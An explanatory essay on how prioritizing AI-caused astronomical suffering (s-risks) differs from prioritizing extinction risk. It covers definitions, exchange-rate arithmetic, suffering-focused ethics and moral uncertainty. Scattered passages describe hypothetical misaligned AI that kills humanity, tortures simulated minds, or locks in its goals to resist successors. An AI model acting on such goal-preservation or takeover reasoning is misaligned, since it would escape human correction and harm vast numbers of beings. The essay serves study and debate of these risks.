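# From AI extinction risk to the risk of astronomical suffering

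## What changes when the worry moves from extinction to astronomical suffering

Researchers who worry about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly work to prevent AI from killing everyone or permanently taking control of the world from humans. A much smaller group gives priority to the danger that AI systems will cause or permit suffering among astronomical numbers of beings, possibly in a future worse than no future at all. They call this danger a suffering risk, or s-risk. Fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, according to *S-risks*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

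Extinction is the better-known worry. In 2023 many senior AI researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

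One can take extinction risk from AI seriously without any theory about the far future. Writing as a mathematician new to the subject, Gowers (2026) estimated in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. The case for putting s-risks first does need such a theory, because nearly all the beings it concerns do not exist yet.

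### Extinction risk, existential risk and s-risk

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out, in this debate mainly because of advanced AI. Existential risk is broader. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined it as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Only one of Bostrom's four classes of disaster, the "bang", is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humans live on but never develop into anything more. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilization gradually and irrevocably loses what people value. The paper lists AI among the bangs, with the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing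 the person who asked.

Current reference works still use "existential risk" in its broad sense. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the now common wording, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". In everyday use the term is narrower. Gowers says explicitly that "x-risk", the usual abbreviation, means only extinction by AI, and other people use it that way without saying so. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by the researcher Samuel Marks and asked, with some exasperation, which outcomes could be similarly bad.

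*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose main concern is such risks, defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Significance here is relative to the future suffering that we should expect anyway and that someone could influence. In *S-risks* (2017), a conference talk, Max Daniel of the same group instead defined them as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The two definitions can give different results. A civilization that spans a million planets, each with as much suffering as Earth has had, would easily meet Daniel's definition. Whether it meets Althaus and Gloor's depends on how much suffering a well-informed forecaster would have expected anyway.

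An AI catastrophe can involve extinction, astronomical suffering, both or neither. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, gives the examples below. All involve a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people wanted from it.

| | Humanity dies out | Humanity does not die out |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | The AI kills everyone, then simulates many alien civilizations whose members suffer | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
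| **No astronomical suffering** | The AI kills everyone | The AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but causes no immense suffering |

The top-left cell is easy to overlook. Human extinction doesn't necessarily prevent an s-risk, because the AI that caused it could keep building. 80,000 Hours points out that technology could keep advancing after humans are gone, and that the victims could be animals or digital minds.

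### The broad and the narrow sense of "s-risk"

Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks, and Grey and Segerie also treat them as a special class, in a note they mark as optional. A universe full of torment fits that description well, since it has certainly lost its potential. Althaus and Gloor's own example of an s-risk falls outside it. They imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, and an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk because 10²⁵ is more than a million billion times the number of people now alive. But only about one being in ten billion is then unhappy, a smaller share than one person makes up of today's world population. The event is therefore not an existential risk, except in the thin sense that the future would have been better still if those beings had been happy too.

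Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, describes a future with an astronomical population in which 99% are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. This is still an s-risk, though many people would judge it a very good future and want it to happen.

Others use "s-risk" only for futures so bad that an empty one would be better. How likely s-risks are depends on which sense is meant. 80,000 Hours, which notes that several definitions are in use, thinks it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, and potentially far more than Earth has seen. It guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself. A speaker who switches between the senses can mislead an audience. If he shows that s-risks in the broad sense are fairly likely, then adds that s-risks in the narrow sense are worse than extinction,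 the audience may conclude that something worse than extinction is fairly likely, which doesn't follow. It is safer to keep "s-risk" for the broad sense and to write "outcome worse than extinction" for the narrow one.

### Exchange rates

People can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree on whether it is worse than an empty one, because they differ on how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor define a person's normative exchange rate as the number of units of happiness that, on that person's values, make up for one unit of suffering. If a future contains H units of happiness and S units of suffering, a person with exchange rate N will judge it better than an empty one when H − N × S is above zero, or equivalently when H/S is greater than N.

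If we assume for simplicity that each happy life contains as much happiness as each unhappy life contains suffering, Althaus and Gloor's future is better than an empty one for anyone whose exchange rate is below ten billion. For Gloor's future with 1% in misery, the rate must be below 99. Daniel mentions a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, for which the rate must be below 3. So a person with an exchange rate of 10 would prefer the future with 1% in misery to an empty universe, but would reject Daniel's. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering has no finite rate, and would reject all three futures if they contained suffering of that kind.

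Althaus and Gloor warn that estimates of the ratio between future happiness and suffering seem meaningless unless one states the exchange rate used to compare the two. For the sake of discussion, they treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally large.

The same inequality applies to work against extinction. Althaus and Gloor compare this work to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A tiny portion of the tickets are utopias by almost anyone's standards, other good ones mix vast happiness with some serious suffering, and the bad ones contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. If a project raises the chance of survival by p, its expected value is p × (H − N × S), where H and S are now averages over everything that survival might bring. This value is negative if N is high enough. Althaus and Gloor argue that people with such values should try to improve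 the futures that survival could bring instead of making survival as likely as possible. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely, extremely happy futures, so the average can look good even when the typical surviving future does not.

The sum assigns extinction a value of zero, which is wrong if the AI that causes it goes on to create suffering of its own. But the sum does show where the disagreement lies. Bostrom identified the same point in 2002, when he noted that calling extinction a disaster implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse.

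### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Gloor sorts moral views by what follows from them in practice. A view is downside-focused if, given the facts, its holders should mainly work to prevent bad futures, and upside-focused if they should mainly work to secure very good ones. The label therefore depends on facts as well as values. Suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, usually leads to a downside focus. But someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally can also have a downside-focused view if bad futures turn out to be much easier to prevent than good ones are to bring about.

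Gloor illustrates the difference with two possible futures, each with a 10% chance. In one, life on Earth continues as it is today, with its misery confined to one planet. In the other, a civilization settles space and creates suffering on a cosmic scale, with little or no happiness. Cutting the chance of the cosmic future by one percentage point would prevent more suffering than turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise, because the cosmic future contains so much more of it. For someone with an upside-focused view, the best outcome is a flourishing civilization across many galaxies, and a small paradise on Earth may hardly count as a success. Many people with this view accept that a hellish future would be worse than extinction. They disagree with people focused on preventing suffering about how much suffering, or risk of suffering, a future may contain before it stops being worth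 bringing about.

A person can look past extinction without being downside-focused. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which compares the value of surviving with the value of flourishing, supposes that humanity has a 20% chance of not surviving and that, if it does survive, its future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing the whole risk to survival would then gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. This is an argument for caring about the quality of the future, but the loss it measures is unrealized value, and the numbers would be the same even if the future contained no suffering.

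### What the further step adds

Unlike Gowers's figure of eight million lives, the argument that made extinction the top priority for many philanthropists depends on a view about distant generations. It comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It assumes that future beings matter morally, that their number could be astronomical, and that people alive today can influence those beings' fate through AI. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, explained that the argument depends heavily on that number. If humanity merely stayed on Earth for a long time and kept meeting new dangers, averting one danger now would not protect all later generations. Cotra and colleagues found the case for putting existential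 risk first convincing only given the prospect of a civilization that spreads through space and becomes very hard to destroy.

The longtermist argument usually also assumes that creating happy lives is good, so their absence is a loss. People who worry about s-risks don't need this assumption, because a being in torment is badly off whatever one thinks about beings who never exist.

However terrible s-risks would be, working on them makes sense only if they could happen and someone could reduce them. Daniel therefore rejects the short argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, and that s-risks are the worst risks. Someone who accepts the longtermist case and wants to move on to s-risks has to add the following premises.

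- Suffering has extra weight against happiness, or something else does the same job. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a writer on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can, names one substitute: people who judge acts by their results, by duties or by character can all want to prevent vast disasters with many very badly off victims.
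- Very bad futures have a chance too large to neglect. Daniel held that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction through AI, since suffering could arise by accident or through conflict as well as from malice. 80,000 Hours' guess about outcomes worse than extinction is far lower, and part of that gap may come from the definitions.
- People can now influence which values and systems prevail, and the influence lasts. This asks for more than getting humanity through a dangerous period. Disaster shelters may help people survive, Daniel observed, but to a first approximation they leave the course of the future after survival unchanged. A superintelligent AI that by default shut itself down after 1,000 years would do the reverse: it would hardly lower extinction risk, yet it would rule out suffering that goes on for longer.

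How strong each premise must be depends on the others. A person who gives suffering much more weight than happiness can justify focusing on astronomical suffering even if it is unlikely, while a person who weighs the two equally needs a higher probability or an unusually effective way to help.

### A later stop on the train

In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Cotra compared this style of reasoning to "a train going to crazy town", where each stop is a stranger conclusion than the last. The name is meant more as a joke than as a judgment. Colleagues who fund work on global health or farm animals get off before the point where only existential risk matters. Longtermists stay on, and Cotra remarked that "there may be further stops". According to the forum post *When to get off the train to crazy town*, nobody has found crazy town yet, and trains back run as often as trains out.

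Giving priority to s-risks counts as a later stop because people usually get there through the longtermist premises about future beings and their numbers. It also means giving up the aim that most longtermists put first, which is to make sure that humanity has a future. But the move from extinction to s-risks requires added premises, and a longtermist who rejects any of them can stop at extinction without contradicting the earlier ones. In this respect the train image is misleading. In *The train to crazy town*, another forum writer says that no stop seems to assume any new premises, since all of them follow from weighing everyone's experiences and preferences impartially, and that there may therefore be no coherent way to accept one stop and refuse the next.

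## The case for putting astronomical suffering first

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, wrote one of the earliest statements of the position, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last revised in 2019). He estimates about a 70% chance that humans or their successors, if they colonize space, will cause more suffering than they reduce. The estimate leaves out happiness, so someone could accept it and still expect a wonderful future on balance.

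Tomasik's main reason is that capturing more energy could lead to more suffering. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured much more could run vastly more computation. Some of that computation might be sentient, such as simulated animals in a model of evolution or "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger AI system that do useful work and feel something like pain. Unless suffering is exceedingly rare among such minds, more computation means more suffering. Tomasik therefore advises people to work on making an intergalactic future more humane if it happens, rather than on ensuring that it happens.

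Later writers turned this worry into an argument with explicit premises. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, listed three, and in 2023 Anthony DiGiovanni set them out at greater length in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*:

- **Longtermism.** We should focus on the long-term future, because most of the beings we could affect will live there and because we can predictably affect them for the better.
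- **Priority for suffering.** Reducing intense suffering is a fundamental moral responsibility and belongs among the top priorities for anyone who wants to improve that future.
- **Worst-case focus.** The most effective way to reduce intense suffering in the long run is to try to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

People who work against extinction for the sake of future generations already accept longtermism. The other two premises lead from there to prioritizing s-risks. Each premise can be held more or less strongly, and Baumann endorses only moderate versions, which imply that work on s-risks is valuable but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

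### Whether anyone can steer the far future

Longtermists have argued at length that future beings matter as much as present ones, but the claim that we can help them is harder to defend. The effects of an action today spread and interact for millions of years, and we may be unable to tell whether they are good or bad on balance, a predicament philosophers call cluelessness.

DiGiovanni's answer relies on persistent states, conditions that last for a very long time once the world has entered them. If the world could soon settle into either of two such states, one much more prone to astronomical suffering than the other, someone who can make the safer state more likely has to forecast only the events that lead into it, which may take decades, and not everything that happens afterwards. AI is the main candidate for causing such a state. An AI that pursues a goal has a reason to keep that goal,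 since a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve it. If the first AI able to defeat its rivals also fixes its goals in place, those goals could shape everything that follows, and people alive today may influence what they are.

DiGiovanni concedes that it might still be very hard to tell which persistent states are dangerous. This is a bigger problem for s-risk work than for work against extinction, because extinction is clearly permanent and can be recognized without a theory of future societies. Two long-lasting civilizations, however, could look much alike at the start and eventually contain vastly different amounts of suffering.

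Baumann raises another objection, which applies to longtermists generally. If the future is vast, a vast number of later people will also help to shape it, so each person's share of the influence shrinks as the stakes grow. The two effects might cancel exactly. Baumann replies that earlier people can influence later ones, but not the reverse. If a civilization spreads from Earth across the galaxy, all its members will be successors of the small population that lived before it left.

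### Why suffering comes first

The case for prioritizing suffering rests partly on values and partly on what works. For the values part, DiGiovanni groups together several conflicting views. Some give suffering more weight, so that adding suffering is acceptable only if it also brings about a much greater amount of good. Lexical threshold views hold that no amount of good can make up for the worst suffering. A third group accepts the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts only the Asymmetry need not think that relieving suffering matters more than making existing people happier. But most of the lives at stake in the far future have yet to begin, and the Asymmetry implies, as the other views do, that we should prevent the miserable ones.

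A common reason for treating suffering and happiness differently is that suffering is a problem for someone, but a happy life that never begins is not. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a reply to the prominent longtermist philosopher William MacAskill, Magnus Vinding argues that the absence of pleasure needs no fixing as long as no existing being is deprived of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* draws a similar contrast between dying, which usually involves suffering or frustrated wishes, and never having existed, which involves neither.

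A more recent defense does not depend on adding up happiness and suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, starts from ordinary judgments about when we may expose other people to danger. Suppose you find a badly injured person and drive fast to the hospital to spare them a lifetime of pain. Most of us would accept the slightly greater risk to pedestrians, but it would be wrong to drive that way only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a benefit that relieves nothing bad a "pure benefit" and holds that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering, without their consent, for the pure benefit of others. A happy life for someone who would otherwise never have existed looks like a pure benefit. Knutsson concludes that we should generally limit measures against extinction to those that also reduce the risk of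 severe, large-scale suffering, or at least do not increase it.

The driving example is persuasive, but it doesn't cover everything that work against extinction achieves. Stopping an AI from killing eight billion people would spare them violent deaths, so it would prevent harm as well as preserve benefits. Knutsson's argument counts against risking torment to fill the galaxy with happy people, but it has much less force against protecting people who are already alive.

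The claim about what works needs no unusual values, only that suffering be easier to prevent than happiness is to create.

### Why aim at the worst outcomes

A person could accept longtermism and the priority of reducing suffering and still work on something else, such as permanently ending disease, poverty and factory farming. DiGiovanni gives two conditions under which it is better to focus on preventing the worst outcomes.

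The case depends first on the suffering having a few large causes that people today can influence. DiGiovanni compares suffering without such causes to mental illness. If most cases of mental illness have no common root, someone who wants to improve mental health may have to choose among many separate treatments. If future suffering were like that, there would be no single event to prevent.

The case also holds only if moving from the worst futures to a middling one prevents far more suffering than moving from a middling future to a perfect one. In Gloor's example, life on Earth has a 10% chance of continuing as it is, and there is also a 10% chance of a cosmic future full of suffering.

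If the Earth-bound future contains 1 unit of suffering and the cosmic future contains K units, a project that turned every Earth-bound future into a paradise would remove 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 units in expectation. A project that lowered the chance of the cosmic future from 10% to 9%, putting an Earth-bound future in its place, would remove 0.01 × (K − 1) units, which is more than 0.1 if K is greater than 11. Gloor had much larger values of K in mind. If K were a billion, the second project would remove about 100 million times as much suffering as the first.

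The result does not depend on the 10% figure, which is a reason for some unease. With K at a billion, lowering the chance of the cosmic future by one in ten billion would match the entire paradise project. An argument that works at almost any probability resembles Pascal's wager, in which hell is so bad that a person should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. Daniel rejects the comparison because Pascal took one hell from one ancient collection of books and had no grounds for thinking it more probable than any rival hell, whereas worries about s-risks draw on evidence about technology and how people have used it. Baumann is less sure, and sees only a fine line between taking expected values seriously and reasoning like Pascal. Baumann is also unsure how much of the expected suffering lies in the very worst futures and how much in ordinary bad ones, and therefore supports a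 moderate rather than exclusive focus on the worst cases.

DiGiovanni argues that if later generations keep control of their future, they will probably have both the means and the will to end disease and poverty without our help. Working on those problems now is therefore less urgent than preventing a disaster that nobody could undo. DiGiovanni is less confident that later generations will relieve the suffering of wild animals.

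Suffering on Earth has also grown very quickly once already, as a side effect of something people wanted for other reasons. DiGiovanni reports that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and that the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020. Few of the people responsible wished the animals any harm. A sevenfold rise on one planet is far smaller than a cosmic catastrophe, but in this case new technology made people richer and greatly increased suffering at the same time.

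### Lottery tickets

Althaus and Gloor suggest that work against extinction is like buying lottery tickets over possible futures, some good and some horrific. A project that only makes survival more likely is like buying more tickets with the same mix of outcomes. Althaus and Gloor would have people with suffering-focused values work on removing the horrific outcomes instead.

Many projects both make humanity more likely to survive and improve the futures in which it does. Althaus and Gloor think that greater global stability would probably do both, and that some work on AI safety could lower the risks of both extinction and astronomical suffering. Disaster shelters may make survival more likely but the average surviving future worse. They could help humanity survive a collapse, but the people who rebuilt might have worse values and compete more fiercely than people do now, so these added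 futures might be worse than those in which humanity would have survived without shelters.

Tomasik uses a darker image, the city of Omelas in Ursula Le Guin's story, where everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. *Omelas and Space Colonization*, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls space settlement a type of Omelas because nobody could ever lower the chance of a dystopia far enough, and adds that the comparison is too kind to space settlement. Someone who dislikes the lottery may only object to the odds and would play if they improved, whereas someone who walks away from Omelas thinks that a good outcome for most people doesn't justify what happens to the victim, however good the odds are.

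### Comparing the two kinds of work

A small calculation can show how much better suffering work has to be to take priority under any given set of assumptions, which the lottery image does not show. As before, let H and S be the expected happiness and suffering in a surviving future, and let extinction count as zero. Let r be the exchange rate.

A project that raises the chance of survival by a is worth

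a(H − rS).

Another project leaves the chance of survival, q, where it is, and cuts the suffering in surviving futures by a fraction b without reducing the happiness. It is worth

qbrS,

where q appears because the cut makes no difference if humanity dies out first. Suffering work is therefore the better choice when

b > a(H − rS) / (qrS).

Let H be 100, S be 1 and q be 0.9. The last column of the table below gives the cut in suffering that would be as valuable as a project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point (a = 0.01).

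| Exchange rate r | Value of a surviving future, H − rS | Suffering work wins if b exceeds | Cut that matches one point of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 110a | 110%, which is impossible |
| 10 | 90 | 10a | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 1.1a | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | any cut at all |

At an exchange rate of 10, an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth 0.01 × 90, or 0.9 units. A 10% cut in suffering is also worth 0.9 units (0.9 × 0.1 × 10 × 1). At an exchange rate of 1, ending all future suffering would be worth less than the extra percentage point. At 100, survival is worth nothing, so any reduction in suffering is worth more.

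The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured H or S, but the formula shows which inputs matter. The chance of survival matters little, since halving q to 0.45 would only double the required cut. The exchange rate and the ratio of happiness to suffering matter far more. Althaus treats these as the two central quantities in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, and Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, multiplies the exchange rate by the expected ratio of suffering to happiness. In the table this product is r/100. When it is close to zero, extinction work has a large advantage, and when it reaches 1, survival has no value.

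People differ widely on both quantities. Some prominent effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too high, because such an extreme forecast leaves hardly any room for surprises or for mistakes in one's model of the future. If H is a million and r is 10, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 is worth more than ending all future suffering. In the LessWrong post *Why aren't more of us working to prevent AI hell*, by contrast, the writer would accept one second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, an exchange rate of roughly 300 million. At that rate, survival has a large negative value even if happiness exceeds suffering a million times over. The writer calls the figure highly unstable, and it shifts from one imagined trade to the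 next. The formula can't settle the dispute, because sincere people put in numbers that give opposite answers.

The choice also depends on the relation between a and b, meaning what the same money and effort can achieve on each side. Baumann considers this a better question than how much happiness and suffering the future will contain, because even a mostly happy future can contain suffering that is easy to prevent. In the example, even someone with an exchange rate of 1 should prefer suffering work if the resources that would raise the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point could instead cut future suffering by more than 11%.

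The calculation needs a correction if an AI that wiped out humanity would then create E units of suffering itself. Human survival would also avert that suffering, so the value of the extinction project becomes a(H − rS + rE). If E equals S, the suffering terms cancel and the project is worth aH at every exchange rate. Someone who cares a great deal about suffering would then have as much reason as anyone else to welcome human survival.

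Tomasik considers a similar correction for aliens, who might settle our part of the universe if we don't. Suppose that settlement guided by human values causes half a unit of suffering, that any other settlement causes a whole unit, and that humans have a 50% chance of losing control of their settlement. Settlement from Earth then causes 0.75 units in expectation. It reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident.

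In the example, survival has negative value for anyone whose exchange rate is above 100. People with such views do not therefore recommend extinction. Tomasik expects others to develop AI and settle space whatever suffering reducers do, so opposing them has only a tiny chance of complete success. A compromise, in which suffering reducers accept space settlement and its supporters take precautions against suffering, has a much better chance of achieving a good part of what suffering reducers want. Althaus and Gloor likewise advise close cooperation with people who work against extinction. In practice, suffering reducers work to improve the future that others are trying to secure. For instance, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes its main research in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* as work on reducing conflict and promoting cooperation among powerful AI systems.

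### The premise that most longtermists reject

The argument faces several objections. In March 2025, during *Existential Choices Debate Week* on the effective altruism movement's forum, users debated whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of the futures in which we survive. One participant noticed that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better. 80,000 Hours concentrates on extinction partly because it considers astronomical suffering unlikely.

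But people who accept the argument as far as longtermism probably reject the priority of suffering more often than any other step. There seems to be no good count, and the best evidence is what people who prioritize suffering report about those who disagree. Gloor's impression was that, after working through the arguments about future populations, more people arrive at values that favor securing a very good future, or at least strongly oppose extinction. Most of them think that happy lives are worth creating and that the future will probably contain far more happiness than suffering. With an exchange rate near 1, these beliefs put them in the top row of the table, or well above it.

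Some also reason backwards from the bottom row. If a high exchange rate implies that human extinction would be no loss, they count that as evidence against the rate. Gloor, writing for people who give suffering priority, acknowledged that many people would sooner choose another moral view than accept the very counterintuitive conclusion that preventing extinction may do no good.

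## The case that does not rest on suffering-focused ethics

Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, and expects far more happiness than suffering, will usually want to secure humanity's survival first. There are several arguments that such a person should still put s-risks first, and others meant for people who don't judge acts by adding up their results.

Researchers who work on s-risks have been modest about these arguments. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, and that the best case for focusing on s-risks therefore rests on "fairly strong normative assumptions or neglectedness considerations". They were asking suffering reducers to present opposing views fairly, so they had some reason to be generous to the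 other side. But they also told readers to put honesty before cooperation where the two conflict, and two of the four, Althaus and Gloor, had made the case for s-risk work in 2016.

### Neglect and ease

At an exchange rate of 1, the choice depends on *R*, the number of units of happiness in a surviving future for each unit of suffering. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, cutting future suffering by a fraction *b* is worth more than raising the chance of survival by *a* when *b*/*a* is greater than (*R* − 1)/0.9.

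| Units of happiness per unit of suffering (R) | b/a must be greater than | Cut in suffering that matches 0.01 percentage points of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 110 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 million | 11,000%, which is impossible |

The last row uses the ratio that some prominent effective altruists gave Althaus and Gloor, who rejected it as far too high.

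S-risk work could get some of the advantage it needs from being neglected. The first people to work on a problem can take the best opportunities, so each later arrival tends to achieve less. Suppose that every doubling of a field's workforce brings the same progress, and that if doubling the s-risk workforce cuts suffering by 1 percent, doubling the extinction-risk workforce adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival. One more person then achieves ten times as much in a field one-tenth the size. If 50 people work on s-risks and R is 100, neglect alone justifies joining them only if more than 5,500 people are working against extinction. If R is a million, that threshold rises to 55 million.

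This advantage shrinks as people act on it. If the 50 became 500, nine tenths of it would be gone. So neglect can be a good reason for the next researcher to choose s-risks without being a reason for most researchers to do so. DiGiovanni adds that a problem is less neglected than it looks if people with other aims are already doing work that would reduce it. For instance, lowering political polarization may reduce s-risks, and many people already work on that because they want better government.

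S-risks may also be easier to reduce. Bringing the chance of a misaligned AI close to zero could require fundamental changes in how developers build AI, such as much better methods for interpreting large neural networks. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing astronomical suffering may require only parts of that work, such as coarse steering of an AI's preferences. An AI could be indifferent to humans and still be unwilling to torture anyone to win a conflict. These smaller problems are worth special effort only if developers would not solve them anyway.

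DiGiovanni also thinks that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. This lowers the expected suffering and so raises R, but it doesn't make these risks harder to cut by a given fraction. For someone with an exchange rate of 1, ease and neglect would have to make up the whole difference. These two factors might make up a ratio of 10 or even 100, at least for the next few people to enter the field.

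### Doubt about which moral view is right

A person who finds equal weighting most plausible may still doubt it, and DiGiovanni argues that such doubt can favor s-risk work. On most moral views, we should prevent severe suffering, but the views differ on what is positively valuable. It may be wiser to do something that is good on most views than what is best on one's favorite view.

However, moral views that agree something is bad can still disagree about how much it matters. Nearly all moral views also condemn letting an AI kill eight billion people. Some longtermists draw the opposite lesson from moral uncertainty and argue that humanity's first priority should be to survive and keep its options open.

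The conclusion depends heavily on how a person combines the views. One method is to multiply the value each view assigns to an outcome by the probability that the view is right, then add the results. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to an exchange rate of 1 and a 10% probability to an exchange rate of 1,000, and expects the future to contain 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering if humanity survives.

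- If both views put the same value on a unit of happiness, the average exchange rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 100.9. The future is then worth 100 − 100.9, or −0.9, slightly less than an empty one.
- If both views instead put the same disvalue on a unit of suffering, a unit of happiness is worth 1 on the first view and a thousandth on the second, or 0.9001 on average. The future is then worth 90.01 − 1, or about 89.

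The beliefs are the same in both cases, and we can't tell from the two views which unit they share. At a million to one, the choice of unit doesn't matter here, because the future comes out very good either way. But on the first scale, a view that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering could override all the others, however improbable the person thought it was.

In 2009, Bostrom described a method that doesn't need a common scale, called the moral parliament. A person assigns each moral view a number of imaginary delegates in proportion to how probable they think the view is. The delegates bargain, trading support on issues that matter less to them for support on issues that matter more. Then they vote, and the person does what they decide. To protect views with few delegates, the delegates bargain as if a proposal's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes.

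Suppose suffering-focused views have 20 of the 100 seats, views with equal weighting have 80, and the parliament must assign ten researchers. Without a deal, the suffering-focused delegates have a 20% chance of assigning all ten. Both sides may prefer the certainty of a compromise in which two researchers work on s-risks and the other eight choose the projects to prevent extinction that are least likely to lead to suffering.

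Althaus and Gloor claim roughly that suffering reduction should get many votes in the moral parliament and that s-risk work should get significant resources. A forecast of a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering doesn't reduce those votes, because they reflect how plausible the views are. But for s-risks to come first, suffering-focused views would normally need most of the votes, and someone who gave them that many would hardly believe in weighting happiness and suffering equally.

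Some people are certain about equal weighting but cautious about outcomes. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* defends rules of choice that give worse outcomes more weight than an ordinary expected-value calculation does. Suppose survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −500. Its expected value is 90 − 50, or 40. A cautious person might start from the worst outcome, −500, and add the 600-point gap between the two outcomes multiplied by the square of the chance of escaping the worst one, 0.81 instead of 0.9. Survival is then worth −500 + 0.81 × 600, or −14.

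According to the paper, such rules sometimes recommend hastening human extinction, which many people would take as a reason to reject one of its premises. But caution also gives a strong reason to make the bad future less likely. If its chance fell from 10% to 5% and the good future became that much more likely, the cautious value of survival would rise from −14 to about 41. This argument needs no extra weight on suffering, but it does need bad futures that are fairly likely or extremely bad. If the bad future had a one-in-a-million chance, squaring the chance of avoiding it would hardly affect the result.

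### Lives that have not begun

The Asymmetry supports s-risk work more directly. It requires us to avoid creating bad lives but does not require us to create good ones (Thomas 2019, *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*).

One defense of it gives suffering no extra weight. In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Johann Frick compares having a child to making a promise. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make more promises just so that more promises are kept. Similarly, if we create someone, we have reason to make that person's life go well, but we needn't create people to increase total well-being. As Frick puts it, "Human wellbeing matters because people matter – not vice versa." Creating someone who is bound to be miserable is like making a promise we cannot keep. *Population ethics without axiology* (Gloor, 2022) discusses Frick's paper at length.

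Someone who accepts this can still weigh happiness and suffering equally for everyone who will exist regardless. But happy lives that have not begun no longer count in favor of human survival, and most of the remaining case for survival is that people alive today have an interest in not being killed. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves about 80 million of those people in expectation.

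Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk involves 10²⁵ unhappy beings. If its probability were one in a million, reducing that probability by one part in 100 billion would spare 100 million beings in expectation. The number of happy beings in the same future doesn't affect this calculation, so reducing s-risks can take priority even if happy beings outnumber unhappy ones by a million to one. But the calculation relies on a tiny change in a tiny probability, and people who distrust that kind of reasoning will distrust this use of it.

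The conclusion is weaker if good new lives can justify creating bad ones. In a talk on the paper, Thomas distinguishes "hard" and "soft" verdicts. On the hard verdict, we may not make the present generation any worse off to create people with good lives. Thomas suggests that the soft verdict may be correct, because if good lives can justify creating some people with bad lives, perhaps they can also justify making existing people somewhat worse off.

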